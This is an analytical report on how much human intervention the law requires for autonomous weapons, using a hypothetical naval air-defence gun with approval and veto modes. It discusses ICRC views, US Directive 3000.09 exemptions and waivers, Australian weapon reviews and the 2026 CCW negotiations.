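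The gun counts as activated when the commander switches it from approval mode to veto mode. In approval mode a person consents to each shot, so the gun is outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. After the switch, any civilian aircraft that comes within range might set off a countdown. The commander can limit this risk by keeping such aircraft away, using veto mode for only a few minutes, or restricting the gun to tracks moving too fast to be helicopters.

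It is less clear whether the commander may also count on the operator. If the assessment must be complete at activation and cover every possible strike, a later veto can hardly make an unlawful activation lawful. The operator would then be a further precaution but not a reason to approve the activation. On this interpretation, the ICRC's position largely avoids the problem of inattention, because the commander's assessment should hold even if the operator falls asleep. It would also rule out veto mode where armed forces might want it most, such as in a busy strait under missile attack.

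The ICRC also holds that technical features, such as a mechanism that deactivates the weapon after a set time or a fuse that responds only to certain signals, do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. The same presumably applies to a stop button, since it protects people only if someone has the time and information to press it.

An attacker whose weapon strikes too fast for anyone to intervene can't simply plead that intervention was not feasible if another available weapon would have allowed it and reduced the harm to civilians. The rules on precautions may then require the attacker to use the other weapon, even if it isn't autonomous. If the choice is between autonomous weapons, the attacker may have to use one that a person can quickly stop. Where a weapon allows no intervention, the ICRC wants it to have a mechanism that destroys or disables it, and a backup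 that deactivates it once it has served its purpose.

These duties depend on what is feasible, meaning practicable in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military considerations. A captain would struggle to explain why the gun was not in approval mode against a single slow contact 30 kilometres away, but approval may not be practicable when six missiles are 20 seconds from the ship. A reviewer could test how fast crews can approve shots and record which threats leave enough time for approval, so that captains do not have to work it out under attack.

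The ICRC wants the reviewer, too, to be able to anticipate how the weapon will behave in normal use. If its design prevents people from understanding, predicting or explaining its output, the ICRC equates using it with firing blind. Giving an operator a veto would not make such a weapon more predictable.

### How much intervention is enough?

McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, agrees with Boulanin and colleagues that IHL sets no fixed type or degree of intervention, but he still derives a minimum from IHL. He argues that because legal obligations fall on people, people must be able to intervene enough to meet whatever obligations they normally have in an operation. To do so, they need sufficient information about the attack, the weapon and its surroundings, and sufficient ability to change what the weapon does as circumstances change.

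This minimum varies with the weapon and the situation. Armed forces already accept that they can't always intervene, since they can't steer every missile in flight and may leave mines unattended for long periods. McFarland also thinks autonomy can reduce the need or opportunity to intervene without necessarily making an unlawful outcome more likely. He therefore treats the requirement as risk management, in which the responsible person watches for and responds to developments that would raise the risk of a violation to an unacceptable level. The risks specific to autonomous weapons include complex software, situations the designers didn't plan for, and a "runaway failure" that nobody can stop.

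Suppose the navy makes the gun's operator responsible for sparing civilian aircraft, but the operator needs 11 seconds and the countdown lasts 8. This arrangement fails the test because the operator has a duty but no means of carrying it out. The navy could fix this by improving the console, lengthening the countdown or using approval mode. It could also give the operator no legal role and make the commander alone responsible, through the decision to switch to veto mode.

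That last option shows a weakness in the test, since a state might lower the required level of intervention by giving its operators fewer obligations. IHL limits how far a state can do this because it assigns some duties directly. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must take precautions, and McFarland adds that those who carry out the attack must take constant care to spare civilians. But it is debatable whether an operator who only watches is carrying out an attack.

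McFarland and the ICRC would probably agree about a gun in a closed area of sea but differ more over one in a busy strait. The ICRC would ask whether every strike the gun might make there would be lawful, while McFarland would ask whether the people responsible could detect and manage a rising risk of violations. A good operator with a good console might be enough to meet McFarland's test. Because his approach relies more on the operator, a reviewer who follows it needs better evidence about what operators actually do.

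### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57 of the Protocol requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended once it "becomes apparent" that the target is unlawful or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Boulanin and colleagues describe two interpretations.

Some states and experts infer that someone must supervise an autonomous weapon and be able to veto its attacks, because a person can't cancel an attack without being able to see and stop it. They also rely on the duty to take constant care, which they think lasts as long as the weapon is active. The ICRC similarly argues that a duty that continues after an attack has begun would be pointless if instructions given in advance were enough.

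Other states reply that the duty covers only what is feasible. They argue that requiring the ability to recall a weapon might outlaw "fire and forget" missiles, which many armed forces use and cannot call back after launch. They also question how much a supervisor adds when weapons operate at machine speed, and say that in air defence a machine may, in some conditions, take precautions better than a person. This interpretation leaves open whether the attacker has to judge what is feasible when someone activates the weapon or when it reaches its target, which may be hours apart for a loitering munition.

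The missile comparison is a fair objection to a duty to supervise every weapon, but it is less persuasive for a weapon that stays active for a long time. The person who launches a missile has normally just chosen its target, whereas the gun in veto mode may fire at something that was over the horizon when the commander activated it.

The duty arises when something "becomes apparent", and less becomes apparent to an operator who is overloaded or has a poor display. A navy could therefore, in theory, reduce how often the duty arises by showing its operators less. The separate duty to do everything feasible to verify targets prevents this, at least where the navy could feasibly have provided a better display. The practical test for a reviewer is whether the console would make a mistaken target apparent while there is still time to stop the gun, which a screen showing only the software's label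 would not do.

### When the override is the mistake

An operator can also intervene wrongly. The gun's operator might hold fire on a missile, mistaking it for a civilian helicopter, and sailors might die. Jensen and Sharp think states need rules for such cases. An operator should bear no responsibility for a decision to intervene that was justifiable in the circumstances, however badly it turned out. But the operator should bear responsibility if the decision was unjustifiable and either stopped the weapon from working properly or led to an unlawful or more harmful result.

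Jensen and Sharp illustrate the value of human intervention with the case of a Soviet officer during the Cold War whose computer reported incoming missiles and rated the data as highly reliable. He did not report an attack, and there were no missiles. They believe he could lawfully have passed the warning on. Under their rule, he would also have deserved protection if his doubts had been reasonable but wrong.

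IHL does not oblige a navy to shoot down missiles aimed at its own ships, so wrongly stopping the gun from firing at one would normally be a matter for military discipline. An operator who lets the gun fire at an airliner despite clear signs of what it is is more likely to breach IHL, because civilians die and the duty to cancel the attack applies.

Jensen and Sharp argue that a commander who has no way to turn off a weapon cannot be held responsible if it goes astray, and they see this as a reason to build in an override. In the ICRC's view, the lack of an off switch would not excuse the commander, because the commander had to be satisfied about every possible strike before activating the weapon.

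The threat of punishment can also affect how often operators intervene. Jensen and Sharp expect people to trust their own judgement less as machines become more accurate, and they want armed forces to emphasise that intervening is sometimes right. Penalties for mistaken holds could discourage operators from intervening. An operator who stops a shot may have to justify that visible act to an inquiry, while one who lets the countdown run can explain that the software identified a missile. Crews in a trial usually face no punishment for a wrong decision, so they may stop a shot more readily than crews at sea. A reviewer who relies on a catch rate from such a trial should therefore ask how the navy treats operators who wrongly stop a shot.

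## How the United States and Australia review supervised weapons

In the United States, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons. It exempts some defensive weapons from this senior-level approval if an operator supervises them and can stop them. Australia attaches conditions to a weapon's approval and keeps checking the weapon throughout its life.

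### The two versions of the American directive

The Department of Defense issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, calls the new version the first major update.

Neither version defines the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that weapons must allow. A single level would hardly suit both a ship's last defence against missiles and a drone that searches for tanks. But a programme can't fail a requirement that has no threshold, so the more specific requirements for testing, training and consoles matter a great deal.

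The 2012 version required a console that trained operators could readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The 2023 version adds that such a console would, for example, clearly indicate which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The hypothetical air defence gun that displayed its firing mode in small letters at the edge of the screen would probably not meet this requirement.

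The Department of Defense also became more cautious about what testing can achieve. In 2012 it wrote that testing and training "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. In 2023 it asked for "sufficient confidence" that they will. This standard is more realistic for complex software, but someone has to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
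| What an exempt supervised weapon may defend | Crewed installations and platforms | The same, including through networked defences, and also uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| What it may target | Anything except people | Materiel, meaning equipment |
| Changes to an approved weapon | Engineers must test them | Engineers must test them, and substantial changes need a new senior review |
| Waiver for urgent need | Cannot cover the legal review | Has no such exception |

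Human Rights Watch noticed that the definition of an autonomous weapon no longer has the word "human" before "operator". The change matters little, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

### How a supervisor changes the review

An autonomous weapon that isn't exempt needs approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman must approve it.

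At the first stage, these officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review. By the second stage, the programme must have demonstrated that the console, procedures and training let people exercise judgment and follow the law of war. Tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does something unintended. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, called the 2012 version of this process "incredibly rigorous".

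A supervised weapon is exempt from the senior review if it fires only at materiel and is used for local defence of an installation or platform with people in it against time-critical or saturation attacks. Since 2023, a separate exemption has covered supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and it does not require the attack to be time-critical. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop a lethal version of Spot, a four-legged robot, as long as it defended itself only against equipment.

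The table applies the 2023 rules to several versions of the gun. All of them fire only at missiles and drones.

| Version of the gun | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Approval mode only, on a crewed ship | No, because an operator selects each target |
| Veto mode, defending a crewed ship from missile attack | No, because an operator supervises it |
| The same gun with nobody able to stop it | Yes |
| Veto mode, defending an uncrewed vessel | No, although the 2012 version would have required one |
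| Veto mode, hunting enemy drones far from anything it defends | Yes |

The second and third versions may have the same radar, software and error rate. The only difference is that someone can stop the second, which exempts it from two rounds of approval by some of the Pentagon's most senior officials.

There are good reasons for an exemption of this kind. Navies have used automatic guns against missiles for decades, and a ship without one may sink. The targets are objects, and the gun stays with the ship it protects, so the crew knows roughly where it might fire. But these reasons would apply almost as well to a gun with no supervisor. The supervisor is an extra precaution if the targets and setting already make the gun safe enough to skip the review. Otherwise, the exemption depends on supervision, and somebody should have measured how well that works before granting it.

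### Who checks that the supervisor can intervene?

Under the directive, a weapon is operator-supervised if its design lets operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The directive does not set a minimum time for operators to intervene or a minimum share of errors they must catch.

An operator who needs 11 seconds to stop the gun, which starts firing after 8, can still end the engagement, but only after 3 seconds of fire. A programme could argue that the gun qualifies as supervised if 3 seconds of fire would do acceptable damage. The damage might be acceptable over an empty sea, but that would be hard to argue if the target were a helicopter.

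The Pentagon's acquisition rules are supposed to require a programme to document why its weapon is exempt from the senior review, before formal development and again before fielding. The console may not exist yet when the programme writes the first record. The directive also sets up a working group, which includes lawyers and testing officials, to advise the armed services on whether a weapon needs the review. But the group advises only when a service asks, and a service confident that its weapon is exempt has little reason to ask.

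An exempt gun must still meet the directive's other requirements. The navy must follow the military safety standard, test the gun realistically against an enemy who adapts, and certify that its operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment. It must also have lawyers review the gun's acquisition and any later modification for consistency with domestic and international law.

Because the American legal review rests on policy rather than a treaty, the Pentagon could narrow the duty to review weapons by changing its own directives. The law of war would still apply whenever the navy fired the gun, but the Pentagon might not have checked for legal problems beforehand.

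The exemption's most important effect may be on whether anyone checks the safety, testing and legal work against each other. In a senior review, the same three officials consider all of it before the weapon is fielded, so they could notice if the lawyers assumed the operator would stop 90 per cent of wrong engagements while crews in the trial stopped 50 per cent. The directive does not specifically assign anyone to make that comparison for an exempt weapon. The ordinary acquisition process might catch the discrepancy, but only if somebody compares the documents.

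### The gun in the American system

If the US Navy bought the veto gun for a crewed ship and claimed the exemption, several documents would depend on the operator, each in a different way.

| Document | What it might assume or report about the operator | Who would test or check it |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption record | The operator can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage | Acquisition officials, with no particular test required |
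| Safety analysis | The operator stops nine in ten wrong engagements | Safety engineers, and the official who accepts the risk |
| Test report | Crews stopped a measured share of wrong engagements | Navy testers, and the Pentagon's operational test office if it oversees the programme |
| Legal review | The operator helps the gun to spare civilian aircraft | Military lawyers |
| Training certificate | The operator knows the gun's capabilities and the rules for using it | The Navy |

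Only the test report would contain direct evidence of what operators do, and only if the testers included wrong classifications that the crew did not expect. The test office sets standards for realistic trials but evaluates only the weapons it oversees.

Suppose the gun shoots down a civilian helicopter eight months after entering service, while its operator is answering the radio. The ship's logs show that crews have been stopping only four in ten wrong engagements, although neither the gun nor its software has changed.

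The safety analysis would have to be reopened, because MIL-STD-882E requires an official to accept the higher risk. It is less certain that the other reviews would be reopened. The directive requires monitoring to identify when changes to the design or the operational environment call for more testing. A radio duty that the testers never included might count as a change in the environment, but the directive does not mention staffing. If the operators had never been as good as the analysts assumed, that would not be a change.

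Lawyers must review modifications to weapons, so if the Navy redesigned the console after the accident, the change would probably lead to a new legal review. Only reminding crews to watch the screen might not, even though it would be the weaker remedy.

The directive also omits poor operator performance from its reasons for a new senior review. An approved weapon needs another review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Although the directive does not require it, a reviewer could add operator performance by stating in the original approval how many errors operators must catch and how many tracks they may watch, so that breaching either limit would take the gun outside what was approved.

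The best argument for a new review of an exempt gun is that it no longer qualifies for the exemption. Commanders must ensure that nobody uses a weapon outside the exempt categories without specific approval. If the logs showed that operators usually could not stop the gun in time, it would arguably not be operator-supervised, and the Navy would need senior approval to keep using it in veto mode. If operators had enough time but did not notice the errors, the consequences for the helicopter would be the same, but the argument would be weaker because the definition refers to operators' ability to intervene.

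### Waivers and the 2026 revision

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved in the senior reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive those reviews. The 2012 version of the directive did not allow a waiver to cover the legal review. The 2023 version leaves out that exception, but it orders legal reviews in a separate part that the waiver clause does not mention. Read literally, the directive would still require a legal review for a weapon with a waiver, but senior officials would not have to confirm that the review was complete before the weapon was fielded. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers and make its reviews transparent.

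In the White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (5 June 2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. A programme that relies on the 2023 exemption therefore has to check that the exemption still applies in the same form.

The memorandum gives reason to expect both faster approval and continued attention to human intervention. It calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". A veto before the gun fires could meet that definition, but so could an engineer correcting the software a week after an accident, and that difference in timing matters a great deal.

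A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks that a rapid update could pose to American troops, allies and partners. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing, or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

Others wanted the revision to widen the directive's scope. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published after the memorandum, argues that an autonomous weapon should include the software that selects targets and directs other weapons, as well as the drone or munition that strikes. This would matter for the gun if the ship's combat system selected which tracks to pass to it. Reviewers who examined only the gun might find that the operator had a good console and enough time, but miss that the combat system had already removed the information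 that would have identified a helicopter. The broader definition would bring that software under review, but it would also cover many more systems and could overload the reviewers.

A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require systems to allow human supervision, let operators intervene or end an engagement, and give operators enough data to monitor what the system is doing. Systems would also have to record the data and logic they used to select targets.

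These provisions would require supervision of every covered system, whereas the exemption treats supervision as a reason for less review. The two are compatible, but if nearly every weapon had a supervisor, whether a weapon qualified for the exemption would depend mostly on what it defended and what it fired at.

The incident repository the committee proposed, which would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, may be more useful for measuring operators' performance. If crews reported their successful interventions as near misses, the Navy could compare them with the shootdowns and estimate how often operators catch errors in service. Crews would have to report these interventions reliably, and they might not if they feared punishment for letting the countdown start or for stopping a shot that later seemed correct.

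The draft would also make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. Yet the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Realistic trials with ordinary crews are expensive, and with less money the office may be tempted to test the software thoroughly but rely on training records to assess the operator.

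The pressure for speed is greatest in air defence against drones, where the gun would be especially useful. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth, in a memorandum dated 5 November 2026, told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". He wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. Legal reviews continue under the memorandum, which directs the services to forward completed reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of its counter-drone task force. An earlier version sent them to a deputy general counsel, who would also have helped coordinate a fielding review. The corrected copy removes the line about the fielding review, and the Pentagon did not immediately explain why.

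Counting inaction as a risk is reasonable, since a base with no working defence may be in more danger than one with an imperfect gun. The System-Theoretic Process Analysis of the gun also counted inaction as a risk, but it gave equal weight to the hazard of firing at a friendly aircraft. If officials must report every delay but not its purpose, a request for two more weeks of crew trials will look like wasted time.

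### Australia's conditions and checks

Australia is a party to Additional Protocol I, so it has a treaty duty to review new weapons. It published a guide to legal review in 2024. It had earlier described a wider "system of control" over weapons, which broadly runs from design through training to use. Under this approach, approval can come with conditions on how the armed forces use a weapon, and review continues throughout its life.

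If Australia bought the veto gun, those conditions would be the natural place to record its reliance on the operator. The approval might state that veto mode is lawful near civilian air routes only if a dedicated operator has the flight schedule and no more than two tracks to watch. Testers would need to find out how crews perform within those limits, trainers would teach the limits, and commanders would have to follow them. After the helicopter accident, investigators could identify a broken condition at once, because the operator had been answering the radio. If the operator had met every condition and still missed the helicopter, the conditions would be inadequate, and that would be a reason to reopen the review even though nobody had modified the gun.

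This is an advantage over a system that relies mainly on changes to the weapon to prompt a new review. The advantage depends on the reviewer writing conditions that someone can check, and on the armed forces reporting when they break them. A condition such as "under appropriate supervision" would leave Australia with much the same difficulty as the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

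The Australian lawyer Damian Copeland has proposed a functional approach to reviewing autonomous weapons. The reviewer asks which legally relevant functions the machine performs and which remain with humans. The answers for the gun depend on its mode.

| Function | Approval mode | Veto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where and when the gun may fire | Commander | Commander |
| Deciding that a track is a lawful target | Operator, with the software's advice | Software, unless the operator corrects it in time |
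| Starting the attack | Operator | Software |
| Cancelling the attack | Operator | Operator |

Dividing the work this way makes it harder to approve the gun just because it has an operator. In veto mode, the software decides by default whether a track is a lawful target, so the reviewer needs to know how well it does this unaided. The operator is there to cancel mistaken attacks, and the reviewer needs separate evidence of how often operators do so in the time available. The American exemption puts a gun in one category according to its supervision, targets and use, whereas a reviewer using the functional approach would see that supervision covers only part of what the law requires.

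A reviewer using the table can still give too much credit to an operator who approves every recommendation. The reviewer should therefore ask whether the person performing a function has the information and time to do it, and check in trials that the person's decisions sometimes differ from the software's for good reasons.

### Weapons that change after approval

It is harder to know when a weapon that learns in service needs a new review. Reviews usually begin when someone proposes to buy or modify a weapon, but a classifier that keeps learning can change its behaviour without any such proposal.

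Suppose the gun's classifier updates itself after each patrol. After three months, it makes half as many mistakes with birds, but its error rate for helicopters has risen from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. Operators see fewer false alarms and trust the gun more, while its most dangerous errors become more common. The original trials measured how well crews caught a different set of mistakes, so the trial results may no longer apply, even if the crews are as skilled and attentive as before.

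The 2023 directive covers part of this problem. After initial operational testing, engineers must test further changes to confirm they have not degraded critical safety features, and must look for new operating states. The operational test office can order extra testing of each new state. If a weapon has had a senior review, substantial changes to its algorithms require another. These rules work well when a contractor delivers a new version of the software, but less well if the gun changes a little after every patrol, because a hundred small updates could add up to a substantial change without any of them triggering a new review.

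The simplest solution is to prevent the gun from using what it learns until engineers have tested it. The Pentagon's 2021 safety guide for unmanned systems recommends this for safety functions. The navy could collect data at sea, retrain the classifier ashore, and compare each new version with the approved one. If the new version made different kinds of mistakes, the navy would run a new trial with crews before sending it to the fleet.

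That solution could be too slow in wartime. If an enemy introduced a decoy that defeated the approved classifier, a ship could not wait months for an update. The directive requires tests to confirm that AI-based weapons can be reprogrammed rapidly with new data. A reviewer could approve certain updates in advance, provided that each passes a test on a fixed set of recorded tracks and does not increase errors on civilian aircraft. The test might take hours, but it would not measure how the update affected the operator, so commanders could restrict the gun to approval mode near civilian traffic until a crew trial was possible.

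### Reviews that outsiders cannot read

The American rules are public, but the Pentagon rarely discloses how it applies them. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone or would go through the senior review. Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming.

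The public therefore cannot tell how often the Pentagon uses the exemption for supervised weapons, or what evidence of effective supervision it accepts. Few states are known to review their weapons at all. A state that wants to start can find published procedures but few worked examples, and it may have to rely on the seller's assurance that operators can intervene.

Governments have good reason to keep some results secret. If a navy revealed that its crews need 7 seconds to check a track and can handle only two at once, an enemy would know it could overwhelm them with three missiles or aircraft. Publishing the procedure, as the United States and Australia have done, lets other states copy or criticise the method without exposing a particular weapon, but it doesn't show that reviewers follow the procedure well.

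The Pentagon could release more without revealing how to defeat a weapon. Each year it could publish how many weapons it had reviewed, exempted and granted waivers, and how many of the exempt ones had been through trials in which crews faced unexpected errors. The last figure would show whether the department tests supervision before relying on it to exempt a weapon from senior review.

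## Human intervention in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Each state that reviews a supervised weapon decides what to assume about the supervisor. States have met at the United Nations in Geneva for more than ten years to look for common rules on autonomous weapons, and much of the argument has been about the human role. In September 2026 they agreed on a text that calls for control and human judgement. In November they gave themselves two more years to turn it into an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

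### The convention and its expert group

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its rules for particular weapons are in separate protocols, such as the one that bans blinding lasers. Most states that want binding rules on autonomous weapons would like them to be in a new protocol.

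The convention has 128 parties, and they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). From 2024 to 2026 the group's task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This meant diplomats could write much of what a treaty might contain without agreeing that there should be one. Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired 30 days of formal meetings over those three years, as he told delegates in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026.

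The consensus rule gives the agreed text some weight, because the United States, Russia and Israel all had to accept it. The rule also gives the most influence over the wording to the states that want the least regulation.

### The 2019 principles

In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles, which deal with the human role, legal review and risk separately. Under these principles, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and human-machine interaction should ensure that the weapon's use complies with the law. States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, development, testing and deployment.

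The principles do not connect these tasks. A navy could name the air defence gun's operator as the responsible human, record the same operator as a mitigation that stops nine wrong engagements in ten, and let its lawyers assume a different proportion. It would still have followed every principle, even if nobody had checked whether one person with 8 seconds could do everything the three documents depend on.

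### What the draft text asks of people

The expert group developed the principles further in a "rolling text", which the chair revised during the talks. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists versions from 18 December 2025, 5 June, 7 July and 3 September 2026, followed by the final report. The December version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

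According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch stated for the record on 4 September how to read the near-final definition. The definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose or main function. It would therefore seem to cover the gun even in approval mode, as long as the crew could switch it to veto mode. He also distinguished a class of targets from a particular formation that personnel have chosen themselves. A gun set to fire at any missile is within the definition, but one set to engage four tracks that the crew has chosen might not be.

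The table sets out the December provisions and what each would require someone to do once the weapon is active.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Human action needed after activation |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement and control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for lawful use and effects | Depends on the context |
| Changes to the mission | The weapon cannot significantly alter its mission parameters without human intervention | Yes, but only to make a change |
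| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, an automatic mechanism such as self-destruction, or both | None, if there is an automatic mechanism |
| Limits | Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | None, if someone sets them beforehand |
| Training | Guidance, training, understandable displays and steps against automation bias | None, though it prepares people to act |
| Legal review | Reviews of new weapons and of significant modifications | None |

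Only the first row comes close to making the human role a condition of lawfulness, but there judgement and control are a means of complying with the law. The other rows list measures that states "should" take. None of them requires an operator who can veto each attack.

A gun with a stop button could satisfy the December draft's provision on deactivation, and so could a gun without one that switched itself off after five minutes. The draft also doesn't define "timely". An operator who needs 11 seconds to stop the gun is too late to prevent the first burst, but could still prevent an attack on a second aircraft.

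### What changed in 2026

The limits became weaker in some respects. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) pointed out that the July draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. The ICRC wanted this restriction back because, as it had argued before, other objects can stop being lawful targets before the weapon strikes. The change would matter little for a gun that fires only at missiles, but a good deal for a loitering munition that searches for vehicles.

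In early September the chair suggested wording that left out the number of engagements. *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026), a transcript of the debate, records that Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC were among those who asked for it to be restored. The chair's supporters could say that "scale of operation" already covered it. Norway said that a limit on engagements before someone has to reauthorise the weapon is a very practical way to keep it in line with what its commander intended.

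Norway's point applies well to the gun. If the gun had to stop after three engagements until the commander renewed its authority, a runaway failure could do only limited damage, even if nobody had noticed an error. But in an attack by ten missiles, the commander might not have renewed the gun's authority by the time the fourth arrived.

Other changes affected what people must know about the weapon. Participants in an informal meeting had complained that the December draft lacked previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. By July the text called for all three, along with explainability and testing in realistic and variable conditions. A reviewer could cite the testing provision when asking for trials with ordinary crews.

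The chair's revision of 3 September then softened a related requirement. In another United Nations transcript, the chair explained that it is difficult to ensure that people understand something, so the text would ensure that it "can be understood". The change is reasonable given how training works, but it weakens the protection, because a navy could meet the new wording with an accurate manual that its operators had misunderstood. There is a similar difference between an operator being able to stop the gun in time and usually doing so.

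The wording on legal review, by contrast, became stronger, changing from states "should" conduct reviews in the December draft to "must" by 4 September. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, accepted this on the understanding that each state would follow only its own existing obligations. The December provisions on review don't mention what a reviewer may assume about the operator. States are asked to understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations in its "expected use", but the provisions don't specify whether that includes use by an inattentive operator.

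The chair also removed a paragraph against making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Some delegations would not accept "shall", which they considered treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal.

### Control before the attack, or during it?

One dispute in the final week was over word order. Israel objected to "human judgement and control" because the phrase, read as a single concept, might suggest that a person had to control the weapon continuously. The chair reversed the order to "control and human judgement". Norway called this a major concession. Pakistan worried that "control" without "human" in front of it might come to include a machine controlling itself.

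The chair's suggested version of a later, more important sentence allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the use would be lawful. Norway thought this implied that a judgement before activation was always enough. Ireland proposed that people must also "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" while the system operates.

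Singapore replied that in air defence, when threats arrive within seconds, a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. It added that requiring this ability throughout the operation seems to contradict the idea of autonomy. Norway answered that Ireland's wording did not require constant direct control, but meant that whenever the law requires someone to make a judgement, they must be able to apply the result to the weapon.

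Singapore and Ireland are each right about part of the gun's operation. Singapore's objection is persuasive for a single shot, since no wording can give an operator more than 8 seconds. But the gun may be active for hours. If the crew learns that a civilian helicopter will arrive in ten minutes, somebody has to reconsider whether veto mode is still lawful, and has plenty of time to switch the gun to approval mode. Ireland's proposal would require a gun that allows this, but not necessarily one whose operator can veto every shot.

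The ICRC's position was closer to Singapore's than one might expect. It told the group that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly.

Delegations also disagreed about whether the listed measures, such as limits and deactivation, were compulsory. The ICRC considered all of them a minimum, with details that vary from weapon to weapon. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations, and Israel wanted the text to say that control "can include, where appropriate" the listed measures. Norway praised the chair's wording for making them neither mandatory nor optional. That wording helped states agree in September but postponed the question of whether a state may field a weapon that lacks one of the measures.

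Before the group adopted the report, Türkiye stated that, in its view, "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control at every phase of use.

### The case for binding rules

Austria, a leading supporter of a treaty, argues that humans must always remain in control and that separate national interpretations could undermine international law. Panama told the group that human control is also needed to determine who is legally responsible if the use of an autonomous weapon violates the law. The ICRC wants a treaty to go further than the agreed elements by banning autonomous weapons that target people. The organization finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

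In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft in its current form or a stronger one, and specifically to keep the paragraph on the human role.

Opponents can reply that a rule requiring human control may not make attacks safer. The crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct data and shot down an airliner, and an operator who wrongly stops a gun can lose a ship. States could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the consensus rule, as they did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, but the United States and Russia never joined that ban. Some of the states most able to build autonomous weapons might likewise stay out of a treaty on them.

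Neither objection fully defeats the case for binding rules. Limits on area, duration and targets do not depend on an operator reacting quickly, and a treaty that bound only some states would still govern which weapons those states' forces could use. The objections are strongest against a treaty that relied on a human veto for protection.

### The United States and Russia

In a 2018 working paper submitted to the expert group, the United States argued that the key issue was whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. It wanted practical steps to reduce unintended engagements and let people exercise appropriate levels of judgement, a phrase also used in the Pentagon's directive. On this view, people can exercise judgement by testing the weapon, choosing where to use it and activating it, even if they cannot stop each shot.

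During the September 2026 talks, the United States proposed that people give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. Pakistan welcomed the idea but argued that it might set only a standard of conduct and leave out the capacity to act. If "giving effect" means only that personnel act with care and diligence, a careful commander has done enough "whatever the system was capable of doing". For example, a commander could study an autonomous gun's test results, consult a lawyer and choose a quiet area, and still have no way to stop the gun if an airliner strayed into range.

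A US directive addresses this by requiring that supervised weapons let operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. But the directive is national policy, which the Pentagon can change. Other states have no equivalent assurance unless they adopt their own rule or agree on a common one.

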